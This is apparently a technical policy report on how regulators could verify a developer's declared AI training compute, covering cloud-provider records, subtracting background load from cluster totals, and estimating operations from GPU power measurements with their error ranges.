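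Heim and colleagues would give a company's internal data centres the same duties as a commercial cloud, so that a developer couldn't avoid those duties by calling its use internal. They admit that this leaves a strong incentive to collude on false reports. To counter it, they propose inspections by the regulator, protection for whistleblowers, and rules that keep the cloud business independent enough of its AI customers.

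Close partnerships raise a milder version of the problem, and Heim and colleagues name Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. A cloud provider can also compete with its customer. Since May 2026, according to Epoch AI, SpaceX has rented Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, although SpaceX's own AI lab competes with Anthropic. A competitor has less reason to cover for its customer, but Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, so SpaceX has good reason not to upset it.

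### Records outside the regulator's jurisdiction

Erben and colleagues report that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe. This figure counts buildings, not the compute inside them, but the largest sites in Epoch AI's data, such as Colossus in Tennessee and Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, are in the United States. To demand records from those sites, the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or get help from the American government.

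Heim and colleagues suggest that allied governments divide the work, with each cloud provider reporting to the government of the country where its customer is based. They designed this for American cloud providers with foreign customers. If the customer were an American developer, the provider would report to the US government, and the AI Office would see the records only if the two governments also agreed to exchange information. Heim and colleagues think the agreement to divide the work could require some exchange of this kind. They would also like an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering, because a country that acts alone may drive customers to places with weaker oversight.

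Erben and colleagues propose a simpler, voluntary route for now. The regulator would encourage developers to ask their cloud providers for usage data as proof of compliance, and the providers could refuse. This largely avoids the question of jurisdiction, because the AI Office can already ask developers for documents. But the developer decides which providers to ask, and even a complete set of records gives a total that includes compute used for the developer's other work.

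## Subtracting background load from a cluster's total

A verifier who has a total for a shared cluster can try to remove the developer's other work by subtraction. If T is everything the cluster did in a given period and B is the background load in the same period, the residual estimate of the training run's compute is

R = T − B.

The verifier measures the cluster's total compute, T, measures or models the background load, B, and attributes the remainder to training. This doesn't require inspecting the training job, but it does require accounting for everything else on the cluster. Suppose the example cluster of 100,000 GPUs performs 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, and inference and other research jobs account for 7 × 10²⁵ of it. The residual is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the verifier can compare with the declared figure.

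The cluster's total, T, and the background estimate, B, have to cover the same machines, the same hours and the same kind of operation. If the electricity meter covers the storage servers and B doesn't, their energy ends up in the residual, T − B. If T counts hardware operations and B counts only model FLOP, the residual also includes any extra operations the background jobs performed. Whatever B omits looks like training, so an honest developer with incomplete records can look like one that under-reported its run. A second, undeclared training run would also appear in the residual.

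Subtraction is unnecessary when records show which chips worked on the training run, because a verifier can count those chips directly. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, for example, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tracked 756 GPUs on an academic cluster for 31 days. Each job had whole GPUs to itself, so they could assign every second of a GPU's time to a job. Subtraction is useful when jobs share chips, when the only reading covers a whole building, or when the developer will let the verifier see its records of other work but not those of the run.

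The verifier can subtract the background load in FLOP or in energy. Energy is easier to measure from outside, but the verifier then has to convert the residual energy into operations, which adds error.

### Idle consumption

An idle GPU performs almost no arithmetic, so idle consumption matters mainly when the total is derived from an energy reading. The obvious way to measure it is to read the meter before and after the run, while nothing is running. Jagannadharao, Beckage and colleagues (2024), in *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation*, call the energy above this baseline a marginal estimate, while an absolute estimate includes all the power the machines draw. They warn that the baseline can vary a lot.

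An idle GPU draws more power when a program is loaded, even if the program is inactive. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured an H100 at 71.8 watts with no program loaded and 121.7 watts with an inactive program connected to it. The connection alone pushed the chip's clock to full speed, and the amount of data in its memory made almost no difference to the power draw. Lei and colleagues found a similar gap on all six types of GPU they studied. An L40S, a smaller data-centre GPU, drew about 35 watts when empty and 110 watts with an inactive program loaded. In a separate test, power was still high after 34 minutes of inactivity.

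A reading taken on an empty cluster would understate idle consumption during the run, when most GPUs have a program loaded and draw more power at idle. Across 100,000 H100s, a difference of 50 watts per GPU adds up to 3.6 gigawatt-hours in 30 days. If the GPUs averaged 600 watts, that would be about 8% of their energy. If training accounted for 30% of that energy, subtracting the low reading would overstate training's energy by about 28%.

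The verifier could instead leave some machines of the same type idle during the run as a reference. This avoids measuring at the wrong time but assumes that machines of the same type consume the same power. Vadari found a difference of about 23 watts between two servers with the same H100s. That result comes from only 14 GPUs, so it is better evidence that such differences exist than of how large they usually are. Random differences would largely cancel out over many reference machines, but systematic ones would not, for example if the reference machines were newer or better cooled than the rest.

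### System services

Monitoring, job scheduling and storage software run all the time on a cluster, mostly on ordinary processors (CPUs). They add few accelerator operations, so they too matter mainly for energy. A verifier can measure their energy use by running them on otherwise empty machines, assuming they use about as much when the cluster is busy.

*Ichnos+* (West, Moawad and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters to include these services. Ichnos+ is software that uses logs to estimate the energy use of scientific workflows, which are chains of data-analysis tasks. To calibrate it, a user loads each machine's CPU in steps from 0% to 100%, records the energy at each step and fits a straight line to the readings.

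West and colleagues calibrated it twice on a cluster in Glasgow, first with the machines otherwise idle and then with them running Kubernetes, a system that distributes jobs across a cluster. They compared both sets of estimates with readings from the energy counters built into the processors, averaging three runs of each workflow.

| Workflow | Measured energy | Error when calibrated without Kubernetes | Error when calibrated with Kubernetes |
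|---|---|---|---|
| RNA-Seq | 1.15 kWh | +7.2% | +2.2% |
| Atac-Seq | 1.08 kWh | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| Chip-Seq | 1.54 kWh | +4.9% | 0.0% |
| Nano-Seq | 0.69 kWh | +2.7% | −1.8% |

Calibrating with the services running reduced the average size of the error from 4.9% to 1.5%. The calibration that left out the services' energy gave estimates that were too high, although it might be expected to make them too low. West and colleagues don't explain why.

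The effect is small, but the conditions were favourable. West and colleagues report an overall error of 10.8% across three clusters, and the estimate for one workflow in Berlin was 19% too low. Ichnos+ also covers only CPUs and memory. On an AI cluster, where GPUs use much of the energy, the services would probably account for a smaller share of the total.

### Other jobs and inference

Unlike idle machines and system services, other jobs and inference can account for a large share of the cluster's operations. On a cluster that serves a popular model, they may well use more compute than the training run.

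For inference, a verifier can start from the number of tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter, a dense model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for every token it reads or writes. For a month with 87.5 trillion logged tokens, the background is 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This assumes that the logs are complete, that the verifier knows which model handled each request, and that every token needed a full forward pass. The last assumption can easily fail, because a server can store and reuse its work on text that many requests share, such as standard instructions. If it did so for a fifth of the tokens, the real background would be 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the residual should be 4.4 × 10²⁵ instead of 3 × 10²⁵. The formula also leaves out attention, so it underestimates the background when texts are long. A log that counts only requests is less useful, because one request may contain ten tokens and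 another a hundred thousand.

Token counts are a poor guide to energy use, because two services could process the same number of tokens and use very different amounts of energy. On the cluster that Lei and colleagues studied, GPUs serving live requests used 48% of their energy while a program was loaded but inactive, excluding periods with no program loaded. When the researchers replayed public records of requests to commercial services, this share ranged from 7% to 65%, depending mainly on the spacing and duration of the requests.

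A verifier who inferred the background's energy from its average utilisation could be wrong by almost a factor of two. In another experiment, Lei and colleagues took a group of eight GPUs and concentrated the requests on fewer of them. The group's energy consumption fell to 56% of its previous level, although its average utilisation hardly changed.

The verifier could also use reference machines here, measuring a sample of servers that run only inference and scaling the result up to all such servers. This requires either evenly spread traffic or a sample that covers both busy and quiet servers. For other users' jobs, the verifier needs to know how much each job consumed, which some scientific clusters already estimate.

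### Energy per job on the VISPA cluster

VISPA is a small physics cluster at RWTH Aachen University with 13 computing machines, shared by researchers and students. Eich, Erdmann and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources*, describe how they estimate the energy each job uses, so that users can see their own consumption. Metered power strips record the total for 12 of the machines, and sensors inside the machines give separate readings for the GPUs and CPUs. The calculation has three parts:

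- Each job gets a share of the GPU energy in proportion to its use of the GPU, which the system samples up to ten times a second.
- Each job gets a share of the CPU energy in proportion to its use of the CPU.
- The rest of the machine's energy, which goes to parts such as memory and fans, is divided among the jobs according to how long they ran.

Eich and colleagues calculate "the rest" for a single machine by subtracting GPU and CPU energy from the total, so it is itself a residual estimate. They calibrated the internal sensors against the power strips and report an accuracy of about 10% or better.

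Eich and colleagues also checked jobs that had a machine to themselves. The GPU energy assigned to such a job should match the GPU's own total, and it usually did. The exceptions were mainly jobs that started after a long idle period, when the utilisation readings missed short bursts of activity. Those estimates were always too low, so they tell users to treat the figures as a lower bound. If the figures for background jobs are too low, subtracting them from the cluster's total would make the training run look larger than it was.

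Eich and colleagues present the energy that no single job caused in two ways. One divides it among the jobs, and the other assigns all of it to each job, as if that job had run on its own workstation. Both are reasonable ways to make users aware of their consumption, but when jobs overlap, only the first adds up to the machine's total, so a verifier would have to use it.

The estimates leave out the network, shared storage and login machines. Eich and colleagues couldn't determine the cooling energy, because the building's cooling system also serves other computers. A verifier with only a meter for the whole building would have to estimate each of these.

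Eich and colleagues also trained a neural network on seven weeks of records to predict a machine's power from the jobs running on it. On held-out data, its predictions added up to within 2% of the measured total. A verifier could model the background in the same way, but the error might be larger for a different mix of work. The network overestimated the lowest power readings, so a model like it would give a less accurate total for a cluster in a mostly idle month than in a busy one. VISPA's machines, for example, were idle about 90% of the time during an 11-day sample in summer 2025.

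VISPA and Ichnos+ both measure energy in settings where everyone involved wants an accurate result. A verifier needs a figure in FLOP, and the developer may want that figure to be inaccurate. Assuming a 10% error in the background load is therefore fairly optimistic for a disputed declaration.

### How the error grows

Even small errors in T and B can make the residual useless, because subtraction shrinks the number without shrinking the error. Suppose the verifier knows the total of 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to within 5%, or 0.5 × 10²⁵, and the background of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to within 10%, or 0.7 × 10²⁵. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

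√(0.5² + 0.7²) × 10²⁵ ≈ 0.86 × 10²⁵.

The residual is then 3 × 10²⁵ ± 0.86 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an error of 29%. In the worst case, the total is too high and the background too low, or the reverse, so the errors add up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40%.

If the background is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the residual is 1 × 10²⁵ ± 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the verifier can't tell whether there was a training run.

What matters is the background's share of the total. The table keeps the errors at 5% and 10% and changes only that share.

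| Background's share of the total | Error in the residual if errors are independent | Error in the residual if errors add |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 7% |
| 30% | 8% | 11% |
| 50% | 14% | 20% |
| 70% | 29% | 40% |
| 90% | 103% | 140% |

The European Commission accepts an error of 30% in a developer's own figure for training compute. With these inputs, a residual estimate is within 30% only if the background makes up less than about 71% of the total, or 62% if the errors add.

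An estimate with a 29% error may still be precise enough to show that a run crossed a threshold. If the 5% and 10% are standard deviations, a residual of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 2.3 standard deviations above the EU threshold of 10²⁵, which is fairly strong evidence. The same residual is much weaker evidence that a declared figure is wrong. A declared figure of 2 × 10²⁵ would be only 1.2 standard deviations below the residual, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily explain. The declared figure would have to be below about 1.3 × 10²⁵ before the gap reached two standard deviations.

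When the background is this large, the verifier should measure it more accurately before trying to improve the total. Halving the error in the total to 2.5% reduces the residual's error from 29% to 25%, while halving the background's error to 5% reduces the residual's error to 20%. With a background of 9 × 10²⁵, even if the total were known exactly, the verifier would have to know the background to within 3.3% to know the residual to within 30%.

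It also helps to measure the total and the background with the same instrument. If a meter reads 5% too high for both, the total comes out as 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the background as 7.35 × 10²⁵, so the residual is also only 5% too high. This advantage disappears when the total comes from a power meter and the background from token logs, because their errors are independent.

### Jobs that affect each other

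Subtracting background energy from a cluster's total assumes that a job uses the same energy whether or not something else is running. Vamja, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, found that this assumption can fail when jobs share a GPU. They ran two arithmetic tasks together, one using the GPU's 32-bit units and the other its 64-bit units. The GPU drew much less power than the sum expected from running each task separately. The effect was weaker when both tasks used the same kind of unit.

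Vamja and colleagues then split an A100 into partitions and ran a language model in each of two. When they predicted each partition's power separately and added the results, the sum differed from the measured total by about 40% on average. Some of that error came from poor predictions at low utilisation. Scaling the predictions to match the measured total removes the error in the sum, but they point out that there are no true per-partition figures to check the split against.

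Better sensors may not show how much of a cluster's energy use belongs to each job. If two jobs use less energy together than they would separately, no physical fact determines which job saved the energy, so any division of the saving is partly a convention.

The size of the effect varies by job. In *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026), seven copies of a task running at once on one GPU used 26% less energy on average than the same copies running one after another. One application saved more than 50%, but two others used more energy. The partitions also interfered with one another through the chip's shared power supply.

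If a verifier measures the background jobs running alone, but they use less energy when they share chips with a training run, subtracting that measurement from the cluster's total underestimates the training run's energy. Suppose the background jobs use 70 units alone and 63 when sharing, and the training run uses 30. The meter reads 93, and subtracting 70 leaves 23, about 23% less than the training run used.

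Jobs that perform 7 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP perform 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, however much they slow each other down. But a verifier who calculates the total from chip-hours and an assumed utilisation has to allow for the slowdown. Jagannadharao and colleagues note that a busy network can leave processors waiting for data. If this lowered the example cluster's average utilisation from 40% to 38%, the total would be 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and subtracting the same background of 7 × 10²⁵ would leave a residual of 2.5 × 10²⁵ instead of 3 × 10²⁵.

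### A background that changes during the run

Inference traffic changes over time, so a reading taken before the run may not match the background load during it. If traffic grows steadily over the 30 days and ends 20% higher, the average is 10% above the starting level. A verifier who measured 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month beforehand would attribute 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of background load to training, making the residual 23% too high. Averaging readings from before and after the run would correct for steady growth, but not for a busy week in the middle.

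The time of day when a verifier takes readings also matters. *Aryl* (2022) describes a production inference cluster of about 4,000 GPUs, sized for peak demand. It proposes lending idle servers to training jobs when demand is low, so one server might answer queries in the afternoon and train a model at night. A verifier who took readings only during busy hours would count too much of that server's work as background.

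The training run can also change the background load. A developer might pause its other research to free up chips when a large run begins. The background reading from before the run would then include work that had since stopped, and the residual would be too low.

Recording the background throughout the run avoids most of these problems, but it is more intrusive. The verifier needs continuous records of the developer's inference service and research jobs, which may be just as sensitive as the training run.

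### A background under the developer's control

Random errors are as likely to make the residual too high as too low, but exaggerating the background always makes it too low. When the background is large, a small exaggeration has a large effect. If a cluster's total is 10²⁶ FLOP, reporting a background of 8 × 10²⁵ instead of 7 × 10²⁵ overstates the background by 14% but reduces the residual by a third. If the real background is 9 × 10²⁵, overstating it by 11% reduces the residual to zero, which hides the training run.

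Physical baselines aren't safe either. Kimpson and colleagues decline to subtract a known idle baseline because the developer controls the fans, clocks and idle states. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a monitor that is trained on a recording of permitted work and flags anything else. If that recording is contaminated, the monitor can silently miss hidden training.

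How well the background load can be checked depends on who keeps the records. On a commercial cloud, much of it may belong to other customers, whose use the cloud provider has billed. When the background load is the developer's inference service on its own cluster, customers' bills could confirm some of the tokens processed, but not those from free users or internal work.

A safer approach is to subtract only the background that the verifier can confirm. Suppose the cluster performed 10²⁶ FLOP in total and the developer claims that 7 × 10²⁵ of it was background. The verifier confirms 5 × 10²⁵ of that background, for instance by re-running it in a data centre that both sides trust, a mechanism that Scher and Thiergart discuss. Leaving aside measurement error, the training run then used at most 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is half the upper limit that Heim and colleagues would get from the customer's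 total use. This approach also gives the developer a reason to document its background properly, because any part that it can't document counts towards the run.

Honest developers with poor records are at a disadvantage. If a run used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the upper limit of 5 × 10²⁵ is 67% too high. That limit is still enough to show that the run is below a threshold of 10²⁶. If the threshold is 4 × 10²⁵, the developer would have to find better records or let the verifier check the run another way.

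### No test of the whole method

There appears to be no published test of the whole method on a production AI cluster. Eich and colleagues worked with 13 machines and mostly CPU jobs, West and colleagues with CPUs alone, and Vamja and colleagues with individual GPUs. None of them tried to recover the operations of a training run from a cluster's total.

A test would be fairly simple to design. A developer or cloud provider could train a model with a known number of operations on a cluster that was also handling ordinary inference traffic. An outside team would then estimate the size of the run using only the cluster's total and the records of the background load. Repeating this with different amounts of background load would show whether errors of 5% and 10% are realistic. To learn how well the method works in a dispute, the organisers would also have to let the developer choose which background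 records to hand over.

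## Estimating FLOP from GPU power: the Jetson and V100 experiments

A verifier who knows how much energy a training run used must still convert that energy into operations. The energy check that Erben and colleagues propose does this using chip-hours and a utilisation figure, which usually comes from the developer. A verifier could instead find out how much energy one operation uses and divide the total energy by that amount. This requires neither a utilisation figure nor access to the code, so it could provide the separate measurement that the hardware-based estimate needs.

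### From energy to operations

*EnergAIzer* (2026), which describes a tool for predicting GPU power, divides that power into three parts: static power, which leaks through the transistors whenever the chip is on; a constant amount drawn by the other components on the board; and dynamic power, which transistors use when they switch. The first two make up idle power, which hardly depends on the job. Dynamic power includes the power used for arithmetic and for moving data.

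The estimator subtracts everything except arithmetic and divides what is left by the energy per operation:

C = (E − t × (p_idle + p_fixed) − m × M − k × K) ÷ e

- E is the total energy the GPUs used, in joules, and t is the run's duration in seconds.
- p_idle is the power the GPUs draw with no job running, in watts.
- p_fixed is the extra power that any job adds, whatever its size.
- M is the data moved between the GPUs and their memory, in terabytes, and m is the energy per terabyte.
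- K is the data moved between GPUs, in terabytes, and k is the energy per terabyte.
- e is the energy per operation, here in joules per trillion FLOP.

The verifier reads E, t, M and K during the run and measures p_idle beforehand. It can't measure the other four values directly, because every job that does arithmetic also moves data. Instead, it calibrates them by running sample training jobs with known operation counts and finding the values that best fit those jobs.

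Suppose, using invented numbers, that two GPUs use 500,000 joules in 1,000 seconds. Their combined idle power of 100 watts accounts for 100,000 joules, and fixed overhead of 60 watts accounts for another 60,000. Moving 600 terabytes to and from memory at 100 joules per terabyte takes 60,000 joules, and moving 50 terabytes between the GPUs at 200 joules per terabyte takes 10,000. That leaves 270,000 joules for arithmetic. At 3 joules per trillion FLOP, the run performed 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

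As with background load, subtraction magnifies errors. If the power sensor reads 5% too high, the remainder grows from 270,000 to 295,000 joules, and the estimate is 9% too high.

The estimate also depends on e, the energy per operation, which can change with voltage on the same chip. Dynamic power is proportional to the clock speed and to the square of the voltage. Operations per second are also proportional to the clock speed, so the clock speed cancels out and the energy per operation varies with the square of the voltage. At a 10% lower voltage, each operation takes about 19% less energy. *Energy Calculus* (2026) also notes that the same computation uses different amounts of energy at different clock, voltage and power-limit settings.

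Power draw also depends on the numbers being multiplied. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports that a GPU drew more power when the values in a matrix differed more from one row or column to the next, and less when more of them were zero. Kimpson and colleagues therefore treat the energy per operation as a property of the execution, and derive from it a worst-case limit on what power readings can establish. A calibrated e is an average over the sample jobs, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those jobs resemble the real job.

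### The Jetson Orin Nano

In 2026, a researcher tested this kind of estimator on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a small GPU and a power limit of 25 watts. The estimator used the power drawn by the circuit that supplies the GPU and the main processor, and how often the memory controller was active. The board has only one GPU, so the estimator did not need to subtract traffic between GPUs.

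The Nano is too small for real language-model training, so the researcher imitated it with a script that trained small transformers on random tokens. The researcher varied the model's size and shape, the length of the text and the batch size (the number of sequences processed at once). The researcher counted only the 21 of 26 configurations that kept the GPU active at least 80% of the time, because a developer would want to use expensive chips fully.

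A counter in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, provided the true operation counts by calculating them from the sizes of the matrices that the program multiplies. The researcher calibrated the estimator on 14 configurations, tested it on the other 7, and repeated this for 200 random splits.

The estimates were off by 4.5% on average, with almost no bias up or down. However, 59% of the splits contained at least one configuration with an error above 10%. A verifier who checked seven developers with this accuracy would, more often than not, be off by more than 10% for at least one of them.

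### Two V100 GPUs

The same researcher then used two V100s, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU that developers once used to train frontier models. NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, joined the two. Each GPU held a full copy of the model and processed its own share of the data. After every step, the GPUs exchanged results over NVLink to keep the copies identical, and this traffic gave the estimator a third signal.

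The script again used random tokens, this time with all models in 16-bit arithmetic. The researcher excluded configurations that left the GPUs too idle, and 88 remained, each with ten recorded traces. Over 200 random splits, the researcher calibrated the estimator on two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest. Each split kept all ten traces of a configuration together, so the estimator was always tested on configurations not used to calibrate it.

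| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Formula with power, memory activity and NVLink traffic | 15.1% |
| Formula with power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals | 10.4% |

The network had two layers of 32 units. Its inputs included the three signals, the duration of the job, and several ratios, such as average power. The median error was 10.4% whether the network replaced the formula or corrected the power-only version.

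If this accuracy held on the example cluster of 100,000 H100s, about half of all estimates for a run of 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP would fall between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁶. Assuming a utilisation between 20% and 60% gives a much wider range, from 5.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶.

The other half of the estimates would be further off, though, and the median doesn't show by how much. With the three-signal formula, many configurations had errors above 20%. A longer run probably wouldn't reduce the error much. If a model's true energy per operation is 20% below the calibrated value, the estimate will be 20% too low whether the run lasts a day or three months.

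### Why the extra signals did not help

Dropping memory activity and NVLink traffic from the formula improved it slightly, although the researcher had expected them to explain variations that power alone would miss. The researcher welcomed this result because a verifier can install a power meter more easily than equipment that monitors the connections between GPUs.

The poor quality of the memory signal may partly explain this. It records how often the memory interface is active, not how much data passes through it. The researcher converted activity into terabytes by assuming the maximum transfer speed, which adds error whenever the real speed is lower.

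The signals may also have overlapped, because a power reading already includes the energy used to move data. If busier jobs in the sample also moved more data, it would have been hard to separate the energy used for arithmetic from the energy used for data movement. With only about 59 configurations for calibration, extra terms could easily have fitted chance patterns in the sample. Excluding jobs that left the GPUs idle would have made this worse by removing much of the variety.

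A verifier may need more than power measurements. The most accurate estimator used all three signals, and there is no result for a network trained on power alone. The network's advantage over the formula may come from using the extra signals in ways the formula couldn't, or only from being more flexible. Traffic might also matter more with thousands of GPUs across a building, which exchange data in a much more complex way than two GPUs in one machine.

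### Stress tests

The researcher also tried to lower the estimate as a developer might, without tampering with the readings or more than doubling the GPU-hours. The strongest strategy raised the median error to about 25% and led to a 41% underestimate of operations in the worst configuration. It was most effective against the neural network, which was the most accurate estimator on honest runs.

If the estimator under-reports by 41%, a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would appear to be 0.94 × 10²⁵, just below the EU threshold. A run of 4 × 10²⁵ would still appear well above it. An estimator this inaccurate could therefore catch a large false declaration but not one close to the threshold.

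The 41% is not a reliable upper limit. One person designed both the estimator and the attempts to defeat it, so knew more about how it worked than a developer normally would. But a large company would have far more time, staff and hardware to look for weaknesses. The researcher also didn't establish whether the altered jobs could have trained a useful model in a reasonable time. If they couldn't, a real developer would have little use for some of the measured weakness.

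Finding where a run starts and ends is a separate source of error. The researcher's monitoring program looked for these boundaries in GPU activity, and in one test it counted a single run as four. The four estimates might add up to roughly the right total, but a regulator who compared each with a threshold would see four runs of a quarter of the size. The error figures in the table don't include this error, because they come from recordings whose boundaries were already known. The program could split honest runs too, since large training jobs stop and restart when hardware fails.

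### Power models for newer GPUs

Power studies of more recent chips work in the opposite direction, predicting power from the amount of computation. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark results to improve forecasts of electricity demand. It covers nine training jobs on servers with eight H100s each. The manufacturer rates these servers at 10.2 kilowatts, but none of the jobs averaged more than 76% of that.

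In the model, a server's power starts at an idle level of 1.86 kilowatts and rises towards a ceiling as the number of operations per training step increases. The predicted energy was off by about 11% on average for the jobs used to fit the model and by 5.4% for four others. Estimates based on the manufacturer's power ratings were off by 27% to 37%.

Reversing this model to estimate operations would not work, because the curve is almost flat for large jobs. When the operations per server in each step rise tenfold, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸, the predicted power increases by less than 1%. An ordinary 5% error in the power reading would therefore leave the estimated operations uncertain by far more than a factor of ten. Even a correct estimate would cover only one step, so the verifier would still need the number of steps.

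The model is more useful for estimating chip-hours. Dividing a run's energy by the server power the model predicts gives server-hours with much less error than dividing by the manufacturer's rated power. That would improve the energy version of the concordance check.

Newkirk and colleagues excluded one job from their final fit because its GPUs were active only 36% of the time, probably because of memory transfers. The job trained an image classifier in small batches and used 123 kilowatt-hours. Training the same kind of classifier with batches eight times as large used 30 kilowatt-hours. If both jobs processed the images the same number of times, the small-batch job used about four times as much energy per operation. The V100 experiment required GPUs to be active at least 80% of the time, so it would have excluded that job too. Both sets of results therefore describe efficient training,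 and an estimator calibrated on them could be badly wrong about other workloads.

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compared power with utilisation in nearly 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU. For each type, power rose roughly linearly with utilisation when arithmetic, rather than memory, limited speed. But the slope ranged from 1.2 to 4.5 watts per percentage point of utilisation across types, so a verifier would have to calibrate each type separately.

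For most of the GPUs, the line predicted power to within about 8% to 14% on average. Estimating operations from power would be less accurate. For an A100, the predecessor of the H100, the line rose 4.5 watts per point of utilisation and had an average error of 11%. The A100 drew 307 watts on average at 28% utilisation, so an 11% error is 34 watts. That is equivalent to 7.5 points of utilisation, or about a quarter of the operations.

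When Enskat and Wiesner fitted a separate line for each number format and batch size, the error in power fell to about 1%. They measured this error on the runs used for fitting, so it might be higher on new runs. Still, the drop suggests that much of the V100 estimator's error came from averaging over different kinds of job. A verifier who knew the format and batch size could calibrate on closely matching samples, but that information would normally come from the developer.

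The straight line fails when memory limits speed. At a batch size of one, the A100 reached only 0.4% utilisation but still drew 189 watts, so each operation took roughly 40 times as much energy as at a batch size of 128. Memory can also limit speed when serving a finished model, because the model generates its answer one token at a time. An estimator calibrated on training could therefore greatly overestimate how many operations inference jobs perform. This is another reason to separate out other jobs on the same servers before using the estimator.

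### From two old GPUs to a frontier cluster

The general method carries over to newer hardware, but the calibrated values do not. A verifier would need sample jobs run on the same type of chip, in the same number format and with a similar model. The chips used for calibration would also have to be typical of the rest, since Vadari found that one A100 drew 80 watts with an inactive program loaded and another drew 105.

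The V100 experiment also used only dense transformers, while many recent models are mixtures of experts, which replace some large matrix multiplications with several smaller ones. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) measured the effect on speed on NVIDIA's B300 by splitting one multiplication into four or eight parts with the same total number of operations. At medium sizes, the split version ran at 94% to 96% of the speed of the original. At the largest sizes, some of them bigger than real training would use, it ran at 83% to 88%, and the chip slowed its clock to stay within its power limit. If both versions drew the same power, each operation in the split version took 14% to 20% more energy. An estimator calibrated on a dense model would therefore overestimate the number of operations.

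The V100 experiment also differs from real training in that it used random tokens for both calibration and testing. Real text has patterns that a model learns, which changes the numbers passing through the chip and possibly the power it draws. The experiment's error figures can't include any such effect.

Large clusters also use energy in ways that two GPUs do not. In the benchmark runs that Newkirk and colleagues analysed, servers training language models repeatedly drew less power while their GPUs waited for results from elsewhere. An estimate calibrated on a few machines would miss much of this waiting and count its energy as energy used for operations. The largest job in their data used 64 servers, or 512 GPUs, and they caution that clusters with tens of thousands may behave differently.

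It is also uncertain how well the method would work with an outside meter. The V100 estimator relied on the GPUs' own power sensors, which the developer controls. Enskat and Wiesner compared such sensors with external meters for two types of GPU and found that the readings rose and fell together almost perfectly, with a constant difference due to the power drawn by the rest of the machine. That is encouraging for a steady load on one machine, but a meter for a whole building would also record other equipment, which the GPU sensors did not measure.

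Recomputation uses energy too, so an estimator calibrated on jobs without it could give a result up to a third higher than an honest declaration.

The researcher plans to use more and newer GPUs in any repeat of the experiment, probably by renting whole machines from a cloud provider. A fairer stress test would also need a separate team to play the developer.

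## How much computation a power meter cannot rule out: the A100 study

The V100 estimator was typically about 10% off when no one was trying to cheat. In a dispute, however, a verifier needs to know how much computation the developer could run beyond its declared work before the energy reading became suspicious. Kimpson and colleagues calculated this limit for NVIDIA's A100. If the verifier has a perfect power meter and can check the declared number format, the undeclared computation could be up to 1.16 times the most the chip could have computed in that format. Further knowledge lowers the limit to as little as 0.059 times that maximum, but no verifier can obtain all of that knowledge today.

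### What the study assumes

The developer in the study controls the jobs, the data, the number formats, the clock speed and the state of idle chips. The verifier has only the developer's declaration and the reading from a meter outside the chip. Kimpson and colleagues assume the developer can't forge this reading. They treat the meter as perfect because random noise averages out over a long enough period, though a real meter would do worse.

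The bound also holds only if the declared computation really ran, which a power meter can't confirm. If the developer declared work that it never did, the energy allowed for that work could have gone to something else. When the declared work did all run, undeclared work can only add energy, so a reading is suspicious only if it is too high.

The bound uses only the total energy over a period, not how the power varied during it. The bound is on hardware operations, so the verifier first has to add any recomputation to the declared figure.

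### Why one energy reading fits many operation counts

Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power as

P = r × F + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the power used for everything else, such as leakage and cooling. The main difficulty is that r depends on what the chip is doing. A job with many cheap operations can draw exactly the same power as a job with few expensive ones.

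The experiment measured how much r varies when an A100 multiplies 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. Each multiplication takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ operations, whatever numbers the matrices contain, so any difference in energy has to come from how the chip performs them. The experiment covered all 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of data and two data locations.

| What varies | Highest energy per operation divided by lowest | Source |
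|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 | Measured |
| Values in the matrices | 1.88 | Measured |
| Location of the data | 1.04 | Measured |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 | Assumed |

Longer number formats need more circuitry for each operation. Multiplying zeros takes the least energy because it switches very few transistors. Fetching data from the GPU's main memory takes far more energy than fetching it from the on-chip cache, but matrix multiplication reuses each value so often that where the data was stored hardly affected energy use here. Kimpson and colleagues expect storage location to matter much more for jobs limited by memory speed.

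The A100 study couldn't measure the effect of voltage because users of the cluster couldn't set the clock speed, which determines the voltage. The figure of 1.5 is based on the assumption that the voltage can vary by about 10% in either direction.

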